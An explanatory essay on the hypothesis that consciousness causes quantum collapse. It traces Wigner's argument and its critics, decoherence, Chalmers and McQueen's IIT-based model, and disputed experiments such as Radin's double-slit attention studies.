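Many people reject the view because it seems to require a non-physical mind that acts on matter. Chalmers and McQueen reply that it need not, because a law of nature could link collapse to whatever physical property consciousness turns out to be. They also point out that the usual objections are circular. Physicists dismiss collapse by consciousness because it implies dualism, while philosophers dismiss dualism because physics leaves nothing for a non-physical mind to do. Causing collapse would give such a mind something to do, so neither argument works against someone who holds both views. This is a good reply to the objections, but it isn't evidence that consciousness causes collapse.

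### Shimony, Putnam and the question of who counts

Abner Shimony wrote to Wigner in May 1961 that he found the essay "extremely stimulating", but two years later he published some of the best objections to the idea behind it. He saw no evidence that minds can reduce superpositions. He also asked why different observers agree. If each observer's mind settles only what that observer sees, it is a remarkable coincidence that two observers both read "up".

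Wigner can explain why observers agree, because on his view there is one objective quantum state, and the first conscious being to look collapses it for everybody. Once the friend has read "up" on the dial, the state is |up⟩|reads up⟩, and a second reader can only see "up". This explanation works less well when two people far apart each test one particle of an entangled pair. According to relativity, there may be no fact about who looked first, so the collapse seems to need a preferred standard of time that relativity does not supply. Physical-collapse theories have the same difficulty, and Chalmers and McQueen leave it unsolved.

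Shimony also looked for examples of superposed experience and found none. Blurred vision is not an example, because a person who sees a blurred dial has a single experience, of a blur, and can report it. In the superposition from the last section, one term contains an observer who clearly sees "up" and the other an observer who clearly sees "down", and neither would report a blur. This counts against readings of London and Bauer on which a mind can be in a superposition. It does not count against Wigner, who thought such a state absurd, but modern versions of his view face the same problem.

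The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued with Wigner and Henry Margenau in print, and his last reply appeared in 1964. He objected to a theory that always needs an observer outside the system it describes, since nothing is outside the universe. A dualist can answer that minds are outside the physical universe in the relevant sense. Someone who thinks minds are physical needs a law that explains how one part of the universe makes the rest definite.

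A law that consciousness causes collapse would have to specify which creatures are conscious, and Wigner never did. The philosopher David Albert objected in 1992 that the theory's predictions depend on the exact meaning of "conscious", and that the word has no exact meaning. The theory therefore does not settle whether a dog, a worm or a newborn child would collapse an electron's state.

Chalmers and McQueen answer that philosophers can make the word "consciousness" precise enough. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and arguably there either is or is not. A physicist could not tell from this definition alone whether a worm is conscious, so they regard that as an empirical question. If only some systems collapse quantum states, interference experiments on molecules, cells, worms and mice could in principle show where collapse begins.

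### Before anyone was looking

Bell asked in 1990 whether the wave function of the world had stayed uncollapsed for billions of years until a single-celled creature appeared, or a little longer, until someone with a PhD did. Penrose had made a related objection in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Conscious life evolved through particular mutations, and mutations are presumably quantum events. If only consciousness produces definite events, the mutations that led to the first conscious creature had not definitely happened before it appeared.

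Penrose's objection does not show a contradiction. A quantum state can evolve under the Schrödinger equation without any definite events. For billions of years, the universe could have been in a vast superposition of histories, a few of which contained the mutations needed for consciousness. The first conscious creature would then have collapsed the state onto a history that included its own ancestors and their fossils, so we would find the same fossils we find today.

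What triggers the first collapse is harder to explain. In 2002 the philosopher of physics Barry Loewer posed a dilemma. If the first collapse requires a definitely conscious creature, it never happens, because no creature is in a definite state until a collapse occurs. If a slight component of consciousness in the superposition is enough, the collapse happens absurdly early and will almost certainly leave a universe without consciousness.

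Chalmers and McQueen accept the early collapses. The universe repeatedly collapses back into an unconscious state until an improbable collapse produces consciousness. If each collapse has a one-in-a-million chance of producing consciousness, the chance that at least one has done so is about 63% after a million collapses and over 99% after five million. The argument works only if the conscious component has time to grow back between collapses.

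The view therefore survives the objection but becomes much less plausible, because it implies that for most of cosmic history there was no fact about where the planets were. Supporters can answer that many-worlds physicists also accept superpositions of large objects in the early universe. But in the many-worlds interpretation, nothing special happens when the first animal becomes conscious.

### Decoherence and the friend's sealed laboratory

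An objection from physics eventually persuaded Wigner. It concerns how an electron, or a friend, interacts with its surroundings, and we can explain it using only the numbers from the first section.

Suppose that an air molecule hits the electron and bounces off differently depending on the spin. If e₁ and e₂ are the two resulting states of the air, the joint state is

0.8 |up⟩|e₁⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩|e₂⟩

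To find what tests on the electron alone will show, physicists average over the air. The result is a small table called a density matrix:

| | up | down |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | 0.64 | 0.48 × s |
| **down** | 0.48 × s | 0.36 |

The numbers on the diagonal are the two probabilities from the Born rule. The 0.48 is 0.8 × 0.6, and it is responsible for interference. The factor s is the overlap of e₁ and e₂. It equals 1 if the air is in the same state either way, and 0 if some measurement on the air could tell with certainty which spin the electron had. (Overlaps can be complex numbers, but a real one is enough here.) The probability that the electron goes right in a sideways test is

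½ × (0.64 + 0.36 + 2 × 0.48 × s) = 0.5 + 0.48 × s

| Overlap s | Interference term | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.548 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The electron goes from the 98% of a pure superposition to the 50% of an ordinary mixed batch as the air gains information about its spin, even if nobody reads that information. Many weak collisions have the same effect as one strong one because their overlaps multiply. If each collision has an overlap of 0.99, s is about 0.00004 after 1,000 collisions. For an ammonia molecule in a gas at room temperature and pressure, Tomaz and colleagues estimate that interference between its two shapes disappears within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

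Wigner's argument depends on the laboratory staying isolated while his friend reads the dial and waits for him, because only an isolated laboratory is in the state he wrote down. But his friend is breathing and giving off about 100 watts of heat, so within a tiny fraction of a second, the air, the walls and the heat radiation leaving the building differ according to what she saw. Wigner could include all of these in his description, but he can't catch up with the radiation already moving away from him at the speed of light.

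Wigner's essay did not compare the friend with an unconscious machine as large and warm as she is. Decoherence would destroy the machine's interference just as fast as hers. According to the Schrödinger equation, a conscious being in perfect isolation would keep its interference. The difference Wigner noticed between atoms and people comes from how well they can be isolated, so it gives no reason to think that minds follow a different law.

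### Wigner changes his mind

The German physicist H. Dieter Zeh published this kind of argument in a 1970 paper on the interpretation of measurement, and Wigner supported its publication. In a 1983 paper that Diósi quotes in *Wigner Centennial*, Wigner said he had earlier believed that collapse "takes place only when the observation is made by a living being". He credited Zeh, citing a 1971 version of the argument, with convincing him that a large object cannot be an isolated system, "even if it is in intergalactic space".

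Wigner then proposed a new equation for such objects:

dρ/dt = −(i/ħ)[H, ρ] − Σ ε [L, [L, ρ]]

Here ρ is the density matrix, and the term with H is the Schrödinger equation in another form. The last term shrinks the interference entries that connect states that differ on a large scale, at a rate fixed by the numbers ε. Wigner chose quantities L that describe how an object's angular momentum is distributed, though Diósi says that differences in position usually matter more. Consciousness does not appear in the equation.

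Wigner also gave up the proposal because he came to think it led to solipsism, which his original argument was meant to avoid. *Megascopic Quantum Phenomena. A Critical Study of Physical Interpretations* (2020) cites an account by Hans Primas and Michael Esfeld that says Wigner wanted "a less solipsistic theory" for years before he considered this a sufficient reason to repudiate his earlier view. Mackintosh, citing the physicist Leslie Ballentine, notes that Wigner disavowed it publicly.

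Wigner abandoned the idea that consciousness causes collapse, and anyone who cites the Nobel laureate in support of it should say so. His retraction does not refute the argument for it, however, and he may have gone too far in concluding that quantum mechanics does not apply in detail to large objects. Decoherence shows only that the Schrödinger equation does not apply to such objects *on their own*. It may still hold for an object and its surroundings together.

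### What decoherence leaves unexplained

Decoherence does not solve the measurement problem. When s reaches 0, the electron's table contains 0.64 and 0.36 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A gambler who has tossed a biased coin and not yet looked at it could write down the same table, but her coin has already landed on one side. The electron, the air and everything else they have touched are still in the state 0.8 |up⟩|e₁⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩|e₂⟩, which includes both outcomes.

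An experimenter who sees "up" replaces the table with one that has a 1 in the top left corner and a 0 in the bottom right. This changes the diagonal entries, whereas decoherence removes the off-diagonal ones. Tomaz and colleagues call the unexplained replacement the problem of outcomes, and they warn that physicists often use "decoherence" and "collapse" interchangeably. A linear equation cannot produce the replacement, however complicated the surroundings are.

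The main interpretations each deal with this problem without invoking a mind, as the first section described. Someone may still hold that consciousness causes collapse, but Wigner's comparison between a friend and an atom no longer supports that view.

### Stapp and the power to ask questions

Henry Stapp, an American physicist, has defended a consciousness-collapse theory since 1993. As Chalmers and McQueen describe it, an observer collapses whichever property she is consciously observing, so something has to determine which property she observes. To the Schrödinger equation and collapse, Stapp adds a third process, in which the observer's mind asks "a question of nature". The Born rule gives the probability of each answer.

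For the electron in our example, the question "Up?" gets a yes with probability 0.64, and "Right?" gets a yes with probability 0.98. The mind can therefore affect what happens by choosing the question, without changing the probability of any answer to a given question.

The frequency of measurement can also affect what happens. Suppose a magnetic field steadily turns an electron's spin from up to down in one second. If an experimenter tests the vertical spin once, at the end, she always finds it down. If she makes *n* evenly spaced tests, the probability of finding it up every time is [cos²(90°/n)]ⁿ.

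| Tests in one second | Probability of "up" every time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

In the quantum Zeno effect, frequent tests keep a spin pointing "up", because each test finds it only slightly turned and so nearly always resets it. Stapp proposed that mental effort works in this way. In his account, a person who concentrates on raising her arm repeatedly tests her brain for the matching pattern of activity, and the repetition holds that pattern in place.

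The effect is real, but it is doubtful that minds can use it like this. The brain is warm and wet, and its surroundings destroy interference much faster than anyone can think. Stapp has argued that his mechanism survives this decoherence. Even so, he takes the asking of questions as basic and gives no law for when a mind asks or what it asks. Wigner's account had a similar gap, because he could not say which things are observers.

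### A consciousness that cannot wake up

The Zeno effect is a serious problem for the simplest version of Wigner's idea. Suppose a law of nature forbids superpositions of conscious states, so that the state collapses whenever one is about to form. Chalmers and McQueen show this law has the same effect as testing consciousness continuously. As the number of tests grows without limit, the probability in the table approaches 1, so nothing ever changes.

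A sleeping person could therefore never wake up. Under the Schrödinger equation, she cannot jump from "asleep" to "awake" but has to pass through superpositions of the two, the first of which has nearly all its weight on "asleep". If each superposition collapses immediately, she stays asleep for ever. For the same reason, consciousness could never have appeared in a universe that began without it. Chalmers and McQueen call this objection conclusive. It also rules out the repeated early collapses described above if they follow one another without a pause.

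Their remedy is to let conscious states enter superpositions but make those superpositions unstable. They adapt an equation that the physicist Philip Pearle developed for collapse without minds. Pearle compared collapse to two gamblers tossing a fair coin for a dollar at a time until one is broke. If they start with $64 and $36, the first gambler wins 64% of the time. In the same way, the squared weights of "sees up" and "sees down" fluctuate randomly until one reaches 1, which reproduces the Born rule. The speed of the collapse depends on how different the two states are.

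Using this equation requires a measure of the differences between experiences. Chalmers and McQueen take one from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). IIT assigns a physical system a number, Φ, for how far its causal powers exceed those of its parts, and treats Φ as the system's amount of consciousness. The theory is highly controversial, and Chalmers and McQueen do not endorse it, but they chose it because it is mathematically precise.

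Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, proposed that superpositions of different values of Φ collapse, and designed their model to be compatible with materialism. Chalmers and McQueen object that someone looking at a green screen may be exactly as conscious as someone looking at a blue one, in which case a superposition of the two experiences would never collapse. Okon and Sebastián answer that two brain states are very unlikely to have exactly the same Φ. Chalmers and McQueen instead use a richer quantity, the Q-shape, which is supposed to represent both what an experience is like and how much consciousness there is.

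Okon and Sebastián also point out that a theory of this kind must rule out both a superposition of perceptions, with one term for seeing "up" and another for seeing "down", and a single, definite perception of a pointer in two places. Making experience definite does not by itself make pointers definite, and Chalmers and McQueen concede that their equations might leave some objects superposed in front of an observer with a fairly definite experience.

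The repaired theory is much better than Wigner's because it has an equation and could be shown to be wrong. But it implies that everyone is briefly in superpositions of experiences, perhaps most of the time, without noticing, which is what Wigner called absurd. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that such a superposition might itself be an experience that no one can introspect or report. They admit that this is a significant drawback.

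Even if consciousness causes collapse, it has a smaller role than many people would hope. Collapse follows the Born rule, so consciousness doesn't choose the outcome, and a conscious brain is no more likely to act intelligently than an unconscious one in which something else causes the same collapses. Chalmers and McQueen accept that consciousness has "a sort of dice-rolling role".

IIT makes the collapse theory easier to test, because it attributes a little consciousness to some very simple systems. If superpositions of these systems' conscious states collapse quickly, a suitable quantum computer should fail to maintain one. Chalmers and McQueen expect quantum computers to maintain them, which would rule out the combination of standard IIT and fast collapse. Defenders could then raise the threshold for consciousness or slow the collapse down. If they do this after every failed prediction,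 the collapse theory will gradually lose the testability that made it interesting.

### Four states that do not fit on a line

McQueen, one of the theory's inventors, has since helped to find another difficulty with it. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) describes how McQueen defended the theory while Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, looked for weaknesses and Ian Durham acted as a neutral mediator. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2023, revised March 2026) applies the theory to about the simplest system that IIT counts as conscious.

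The system has two parts, each either 0 or 1, which swap values at every step. Its four possible states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the version of IIT that the theory uses, all four have the same Φ but different Q-shapes. If a change in one part counts as a distance of 2, states that differ in one part are 2 apart, and states that differ in both (00 and 11, or 01 and 10) are 4 apart. The distances follow the pattern of a square, with opposite corners further apart than neighbouring ones.

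The simplest collapse equation has a single collapse operator, which assigns each state one number. A superposition of two states collapses at a rate proportional to the square of the difference between their numbers. The equation is meant to make superpositions of very different experiences collapse faster than superpositions of similar ones. But one number per state cannot generally capture how much experiences differ from each other, just as the four corners of a square cannot be placed on a straight line with all their distances preserved.

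The four states can't be placed on a line so that the distances between them match the differences between the experiences. If 00 is at zero, 01 and 10 must be equally far from it but not in the same place, so they lie on opposite sides. Then 11 must be equally far from 01 and 10, which puts it at zero too. But 00 and 11 are supposed to be among the most different pairs. In one compromise that McQueen and colleagues consider, the numbers for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 2, 0, 4 and 6. The difference between 01 and 11 is then 6 and the difference between 00 and 01 is 2, so a superposition of 01 and 11 collapses nine times as fast as a superposition of 00 and 01, although both pairs of experiences are equally similar.

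More operators solve the problem. Three would be enough for these four states, but that solution is tailored to them. A general rule needs one operator for each independent feature of a Q-shape. For *n* parts with *d* possible values each, McQueen and colleagues put the number at

(2ⁿ − 1) × (2dⁿ + 1)

This gives 27 operators for the two-part system, 385 for three parts with three values each, and more than two million for ten parts with two values each. If the two parts are quantum systems, the count rises from 27 to 99.

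A large number of operators does not by itself rule out a collapse theory. Pearle's theory has one for every point in space, all generated by a single short rule. The more important difference, according to McQueen and colleagues, is that Pearle's operators depend on where the mass actually is, while a Q-shape also depends on what the system *would* do if someone interfered with its parts. The rate of collapse would then have to depend on things that never happen. Switching to the latest version of IIT does not help. In that version, the two-part system has the same experience in all four states, but a collapse law would have to account for more than 13,000 separate relations in one five-part system.

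The result mainly weakens the claim that the theory is easy to test. It is not presented as showing that consciousness cannot collapse the wave function. In an experiment, ordinary decoherence would also suppress interference, and Wigner's 1983 equation for decoherence has the same mathematical form as the equation for collapse. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to know which superpositions consciousness should destroy fastest. This may be impossible to calculate for anything complicated enough to be interesting.

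### Theorems about Wigner's friends

Since 2018, physicists have proved several theorems about observers who observe other observers. People sometimes cite these theorems as evidence that facts depend on minds. Zwirn (2026), in *Reading Convivial Solipsism*, discusses three: one by Časlav Brukner, one by Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner, and one by Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues.

A typical extended version of the Wigner's friend thought experiment has two friends in separate sealed laboratories, each testing one particle of an entangled pair. A second experimenter stands outside each laboratory. She can open the door and ask her friend for the result, or reverse everything that happened inside, including the friend's memory, and carry out a different test. The argument assumes that each friend saw one result that is a fact for everybody, that the outside experimenters choose freely, and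 that a choice at one laboratory does not affect results at the other. These assumptions limit how strongly the results can be correlated. If quantum theory applies to the friends themselves, it predicts correlations beyond that limit.

At least one assumption must therefore be false, but the theorems do not show which. QBists deny that the friend's result is a fact for everybody. In de Broglie–Bohm theory, distant events do affect one another. In physical-collapse theories, quantum theory in its usual form does not apply to a friend or a dial, so no one could reverse the friend's measurement. Chalmers and McQueen's model is similar, except that consciousness causes the collapse. Collapse by consciousness is thus one possible response to the theorems, but they give no reason to prefer it.

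The proofs based on the Wigner's friend thought experiment don't use any property of consciousness. The friend can be anything that can register a result and could, in principle, have its memory reversed, including an unconscious computer. Decoherence makes the experiment practically impossible with a human being.

Zwirn's own response shows how easily someone can bring the mind in after the proof is finished. In his view, which he calls convivial solipsism, Wigner may hear his friend say "up" even though, from her perspective, she saw "down". Zwirn insists that other people exist and that the word "solipsism" in the name is misleading. Perception matters in his view because he defines a measurement as a selection within an observer's perception, but the theorems would be equally true if the definition mentioned only instruments.

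DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, see a parallel between these results and the problem of consciousness. Both challenge the idea that reality is a single world of facts that hold from every point of view. An experience seems to be a fact only for the person who has it, and the same may be true of some quantum results. This similarity in structure does not show that the two problems have the same cause, and DeBrota and List say explicitly that they are not offering consciousness as the key to quantum mechanics, or the reverse.

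### How many physicists believe it

*The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios* (2025) contrasts Wigner's proposal with the common understanding that any measurement causes a collapse, whoever or whatever performs it. At a 2011 conference on the foundations of quantum physics, organizers asked 33 participants about the observer's role. Only two (6%) gave the observer a special physical role, such as collapsing the wave function by consciousness. Another 18 thought the observer is fundamental to how people apply the theory but has no special physical role.

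The 6% is very rough because the survey covered only 33 people. Even if they had been a random sample of specialists, which they were not, the true figure could have been anywhere from about 1% to 20%. The 9% who required a conscious observer in *Nature*'s much larger 2025 survey fall within that range, so there is no sign of a trend. The surveys also asked different questions. A QBist, for instance, could answer in *Nature*'s survey that observers must be conscious without believing that consciousness causes collapse.

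## Experiments on whether conscious observation affects quantum systems

An experiment might show whether consciousness collapses the wave function, which a survey of physicists' beliefs cannot do, but such experiments are hard to design because every conscious observer is also a physical system. Someone watching an instrument warms the air, makes the floor vibrate and usually needs a screen that would otherwise be off. If the readings change while she watches, the experimenter still has to show that her consciousness, rather than one of these physical effects, changed them.

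A deeper problem is that most versions of the view predict no change in the results. Suppose an instrument measures the electron from the first section at noon, and nobody reads the dial until one o'clock. The dial has a 64% chance of settling on "up" at noon if instruments collapse the wave function, or at one o'clock if only conscious readers do, so the written records would look the same in both cases.

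Von Neumann's theorem implies that only a joint test of the electron and the instrument could show whether collapse happens at the instrument or in the observer's consciousness, and nobody can perform such a test on an instrument with a readable dial. Most experimenters have instead tested whether looking changes the ordinary readings, which is easier. Such an effect would go well beyond Wigner's proposal, because either the Born rule would fail when people pay attention, or attention would act on the apparatus through some channel unknown to physics.

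### A message by looking

Abner Shimony, who criticized the consciousness-collapse view in 1963, later took part in one of the earliest tests of it, reported in *Wave-packet reduction as a medium of communication* (Hall et al., 1977). Two electronic counters registered decays from a radioactive source, with one observer near each counter. One observer tried to send a message by either looking at his counter or not, and the other tried to receive it. No message got through, and Hall and colleagues concluded that this threw doubt on the idea that an observer's psyche causes collapse.

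The experiment casts less doubt on Wigner's view than it seems to. Suppose the two observers share the entangled pair from the first section, whose particles always match in a vertical test. On Wigner's view, the sender's mind collapses the pair if he looks, and the receiver's mind collapses it if he does not. She finds "up" 64% of the time in both cases, so a follower of Wigner should have expected the message to fail. The experiment does count against the stronger idea that people can sense whether somebody else has already looked.

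### Missing fringes

Yu and Nikolić (2010), in *Quantum mechanics needs no consciousness (and the other way around)*, argued that physicists had already unintentionally refuted the view that conscious observation affects quantum systems. They based their argument on the double-slit experiment, in which light passes through two narrow slits and forms bright and dark fringes on the far side. Interference between the two paths produces the fringes, which disappear if something records which slit each photon (particle of light) went through.

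In the version they considered, a crystal behind the slits turns each photon into an entangled pair. One member of the pair, called the signal photon, travels to a detector that can reveal fringes. The other, the idler, travels in a direction that depends on the slit, so it carries a record of the path. Yu and Nikolić reasoned that if collapse requires someone to become conscious of the path, the signal photons should form fringes whenever nobody is conscious of it. They derived three predictions:

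1. Fringes appear if nobody tries to measure the path, even though the idlers carry the information.
2. Fringes appear if something stores the path in a form that no person can read, such as the state of a single atom.
3. Fringes appear if the information reaches a person's eyes but she is too distracted to notice it.

Experiments from the 1990s had contradicted the first two predictions, because the fringes were missing in both situations. Nobody had tested the third. Yu and Nikolić suggested testing it by distracting people with standard psychological methods, or by interrupting their vision with a magnetic pulse to the brain, and expected the fringes to be missing in that case too.

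In reply, de Barros and Oas (2016), in *Can we Falsify the Consciousness-Causes-Collapse Hypothesis in Quantum Mechanics?*, argued that such attempts do not work because missing fringes are not a sign of collapse. For example, the first particle of the entangled pair, taken on its own, goes right 50% of the time in a sideways test. If someone also tests the second particle sideways, they can sort the first particle's results by the second's.

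| Result for the second particle | How often the first particle goes right |
|---|---|
| Right (half of the pairs) | 98% |
| Left (the other half) | 2% |
| All pairs together | 50% |

The unsorted data contained the interference as two opposite patterns that cancelled. Sorting could not have recovered it if the pair had already collapsed to "both up" or "both down". Physicists call this a quantum eraser, because testing the second particle sideways removes the chance to learn whether it was up or down. When Yoon-Ho Kim and colleagues did the equivalent experiment with photons in 2000, fringes reappeared in the sorted groups. Yu and Nikolić adapted their set-up from that experiment, and they mention in a footnote that such sorting may be necessary. If so, the absence of fringes in the unsorted data does not show that anything has collapsed.

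They also considered the objection that quantum theory predicts no fringes in their set-up whether or not anyone is conscious. They answered that consciousness could affect the result only if quantum theory were incomplete or inconsistent, and that none of its predictions has ever failed. This is a good reason to doubt that attention changes readings, but it does not refute a theory that predicts the same readings.

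De Barros and Oas argued that, on reasonable assumptions about consciousness, no experiment could refute the hypothesis that consciousness causes collapse. *The Dead-Alive Physicist experiment* (2020) disputes this with a thought experiment in which a physicist takes the place of Schrödinger's cat, and concludes that the hypothesis is logically inconsistent. Neither conclusion applies to every version of the hypothesis, since Chalmers and McQueen's theory has explicit equations and could fail a test on a quantum computer. Tomaz and colleagues call the hypothesis "discredited", which fairly describes its standing among physicists, but that standing is not the result of a laboratory experiment.

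### Eyes, primes and artificial friends

The physicist Paul Kwiat wants to use the human eye as a detector in a quantum experiment, since cells in the retina can respond to single photons. A volunteer would report what she saw when photons reached her retina either in a superposition of two positions or at one of the two positions at random. Kwiat told Scientific American, in *The Human Eye Could Help Test Quantum Mechanics*, that there should be no difference between the two cases "if you trust quantum mechanics", and that finding one would be earth-shattering. Such a difference might be caused by a single cell or the whole retina rather than by the volunteer's consciousness.

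Two experiments used subliminal priming, in which an image (the prime) appears on a screen too briefly to be seen consciously. People then tend to respond faster to a target that matches the prime than to one that conflicts with it. Patterns of radioactive decay determined the primes, and the experimenter looked at a third of the primes beforehand. The reasoning was that if observation causes collapse, unobserved primes should still be in a superposition when they appear on the screen, and reaction times might reveal it.

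Quantum theory predicts the same difference in response times whether or not the experimenter has inspected the primes. Suppose people respond in 480 milliseconds after a matching prime and in 520 after a conflicting one. If the prime has not collapsed, the result is a superposition of two histories, one with a matching prime and a time of 480, the other with a conflicting prime and a time of 520. Whoever opens the file finds one of these, and over many trials she finds the same 40-millisecond gap as for inspected primes. Both sides should therefore expect equal gaps. Unequal gaps would be a problem for quantum theory rather than evidence for Wigner's interpretation of it.

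A more relevant test would look for interference in the observer. Musser (2022), in *Schrödinger's A.I. Could Test the Foundations of Reality*, describes physicists' blueprint for a Wigner's friend experiment in which the friend is an artificial intelligence built on a quantum computer. If the experiment found interference, people who believe that consciousness causes collapse could still answer that the program was not conscious.

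### Attention and a double slit

The best-known experiments that claim a positive result come from Dean Radin of the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS), a Californian organization that studies psychic phenomena. In *Consciousness and the double-slit interference pattern* (2012), Radin, Michel and colleagues shone a laser through two slits and recorded the pattern with a camera. Participants followed timed instructions to direct their attention towards the slits or to withdraw it and relax. Each session had 40 such periods, in a balanced order.

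A double-slit pattern consists of narrow fringes, which require both slits, within a broad band of light that a single slit can produce. A computer can separate the fringes from the band because they vary over different distances, and the ratio of fringes to band measures the strength of the interference. Radin and colleagues predicted that this ratio would fall while people attended to the slits, as if their attention were gathering information about the photons' paths.

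Over six experiments with 137 people and 250 sessions, the ratio fell as predicted, with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁶. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect and the statistical model is correct.) Another 250 sessions with nobody present showed nothing unusual (p = 0.67). A follow-up with participants three metres from the slits gave a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and 100 sessions without participants again showed no effect.

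The numbers of sessions are respectable, and sessions without participants are the right kind of control. But the experiments test a different hypothesis from the one Wigner drew from von Neumann's chain. The camera has already absorbed the light before anyone sees the data. On Wigner's view, a person who reads the data turns several possible patterns into one definite pattern, which has full-strength fringes. To weaken the fringes, something must register the light's path before the light reaches the camera, as the air molecule in the last section registered the electron's spin. For light that can take either path equally, the contrast of the fringes equals the overlap *s* from that section. If the contrast fell by 0.001%, the size of the effect Radin later reported for light intensity, the overlap would be 0.99999. Nobody has suggested a process that would carry even this small amount of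 information about a photon's path to a mind three metres away.

Outsiders also questioned the 2012 paper on technical grounds. In *Did Attention Really Collapse the Photon Wavefunction?*, Pallikari reports that some of the parameters given for the optical system are inconsistent with one another. If so, it is unclear what the camera was measuring.

### A blind replication

The Fetzer Franklin Fund, a private foundation that had helped pay for the original work, commissioned Radin to repeat the experiment under stricter rules. His laboratory did so in 2012 and 2013. Walleczek and von Stillfried (2019) published the results in *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness*. Jan Walleczek, the fund's scientific director, had designed the protocol.

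Radin chose the participants and collected the data, but encryption kept him from knowing which condition each recording came from. He also fixed the analysis in advance as a computer script of about 300 lines. Nobody decrypted the condition labels until the script had produced its results. These precautions prevent an experimenter from adjusting the analysis, perhaps without realizing it, until the expected effect appears.

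The 10,000 trials fell into eight groups of 1,250, and Radin predicted an effect in two of them. The protocol also included a sham experiment, which was identical to the real one except that no participants were present. Walleczek and von Stillfried compare this to checking a roulette wheel for a slight tilt. One spin can't show a tilt, but thousands of spins may show that the ball lands more often in one part of the wheel. Likewise, a sham experiment can reveal a bias that someone might otherwise mistake for an effect of consciousness.

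The two groups in which Radin had predicted an effect showed no significant change, but a sham group did (p = 0.021). Light intensity in that group differed by about 0.01%, ten times the 0.001% that Radin had attributed to consciousness. Walleczek and von Stillfried concluded that the apparatus, or the way the experimenters used it, could not reliably detect an effect that small.

They add in their abstract that the rate of false positives "reached 50%", but there was only one false positive, so the figure must mean one test out of two. The p-value of 0.021 seems to include only decreases in intensity, since a deviation of 2.02 standard deviations in either direction has a probability of about 0.043. Counting only decreases is defensible because Radin had predicted a decrease, but it makes the evidence look somewhat stronger.

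### One false positive in eight

Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020) objected in a commentary that one false positive among eight comparisons is unremarkable. If each comparison has a 5% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

About a third of such experiments would contain a false positive even if the data were pure noise. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, none of the eight results was significant. Radin and colleagues had consulted Jessica Utts, a former president of the American Statistical Association who has also worked on parapsychology, and she agreed that the correction was necessary.

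Walleczek and von Stillfried (2020) replied in *Response* that the correction is for researchers who search data for any effect at all. In this experiment, each of the eight groups had its own data and its own prediction, which Radin had fixed in 2011. Walleczek and von Stillfried accused Radin and colleagues of HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known", which means presenting an analysis as planned when it was devised after seeing the data.

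Radin and colleagues have the stronger argument about probability. Writing down eight predictions prevents people from choosing among analyses afterwards, but it still leaves eight opportunities for a false positive. The chance that at least one of eight comparisons will give a p-value of 0.021 or lower is about 16%. The sham result is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the apparatus. But correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't support the claimed effect, because the groups in which Radin had predicted an effect showed nothing significant even before the correction.

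Radin's case is weaker in the dispute about an additional analysis. Radin and colleagues pointed out that the computer script also compared the *variance* of the readings, meaning how widely they scattered. One of these comparisons remained significant after correction, in a condition where they expected an effect. They took this to suggest a real influence that varies from session to session. Walleczek and von Stillfried replied that the variance test was not in the planned script, and that Radin had added it to a later version, which he sent them years after the original analysis was complete.

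A switch from averages to variance also makes the hypothesis much harder to refute. Attention was originally supposed to weaken the fringes. If it can weaken them in one session and strengthen them in another, an average effect of zero no longer counts against the hypothesis. Radin and Delorme made a similar change in *Psychophysical Effects on an Interference Pattern in a Double-Slit Optical System*, when they returned to a two-year online experiment after others had reanalysed its data and attempted a replication. They described the new analysis as exploratory and suggested that participants' wandering minds might explain the pattern. Exploratory analysis is a legitimate way to find a hypothesis, but testing it requires new data.

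Work by other researchers has not strengthened the evidence that conscious observation affects quantum systems. Walleczek and von Stillfried cite a reanalysis by Nicolas Tremblay, who found significant results in control data, where there should have been none. They also cite Gabriel Guerrer in São Paulo, whose planned experiments gave no significant result, although some later analyses of them did.

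Radin and colleagues prefer to assess the evidence as a whole, and count 28 relevant experiments, 16 by their own group and 12 by three other groups. Of these, 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone should produce only one or two, and they put the probability of the total at less than one in ten million. This calculation is correct if each experiment really had a 5% chance of a false positive. But they acknowledge that some of the 28 were exploratory, and a false positive is more likely when a researcher can choose among several analyses. If the true rate were 20%, 11 or more experiments would be significant by chance about 1.5% of the time, and if it were 30%, about 19% of the time. The one-in-ten-million figure therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the experiments were carried out and analysed in a way that kept the rate at 5%. The disputes about trimmed, added or reinterpreted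 analyses are about that assumption.

Radin and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment, published with the claim that quantum theory "should be interpreted in an observer-dependent way". The observers in that experiment were photons, so it doesn't support any claim about human attention.

### Three failed predictions and one tiny p-value

In *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference*, Radin (2025) tried again with a better design. He recruited 47 people from around the world with experience in focusing their attention and gave each a custom-made optical device. During observation periods, participants received a feedback signal based on the brightness of one part of the interference pattern. The device recorded another part at the same time but never displayed it. Environmental sensors ran throughout, and the device encrypted the brightness data as it recorded them.

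Radin had preregistered three hypotheses, putting them in writing before he saw the data, and the results supported none of them. *Psychophysical interactions in an optical diffraction system*, a summary on the Bial Foundation's website, nevertheless describes the underlying idea as partially supported. By contrast, IONS's *Diffraction 2.0* (2025), an invitation to donors, acknowledges that the preregistered hypothesis was not confirmed.

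Two findings encouraged Radin to continue. People experienced in directing their attention outwards did better than those experienced in directing it inwards (p = 0.008). In an exploratory analysis, interference declined steadily in the part of the pattern that participants were observing, compared with the part that nobody saw (p = 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴).

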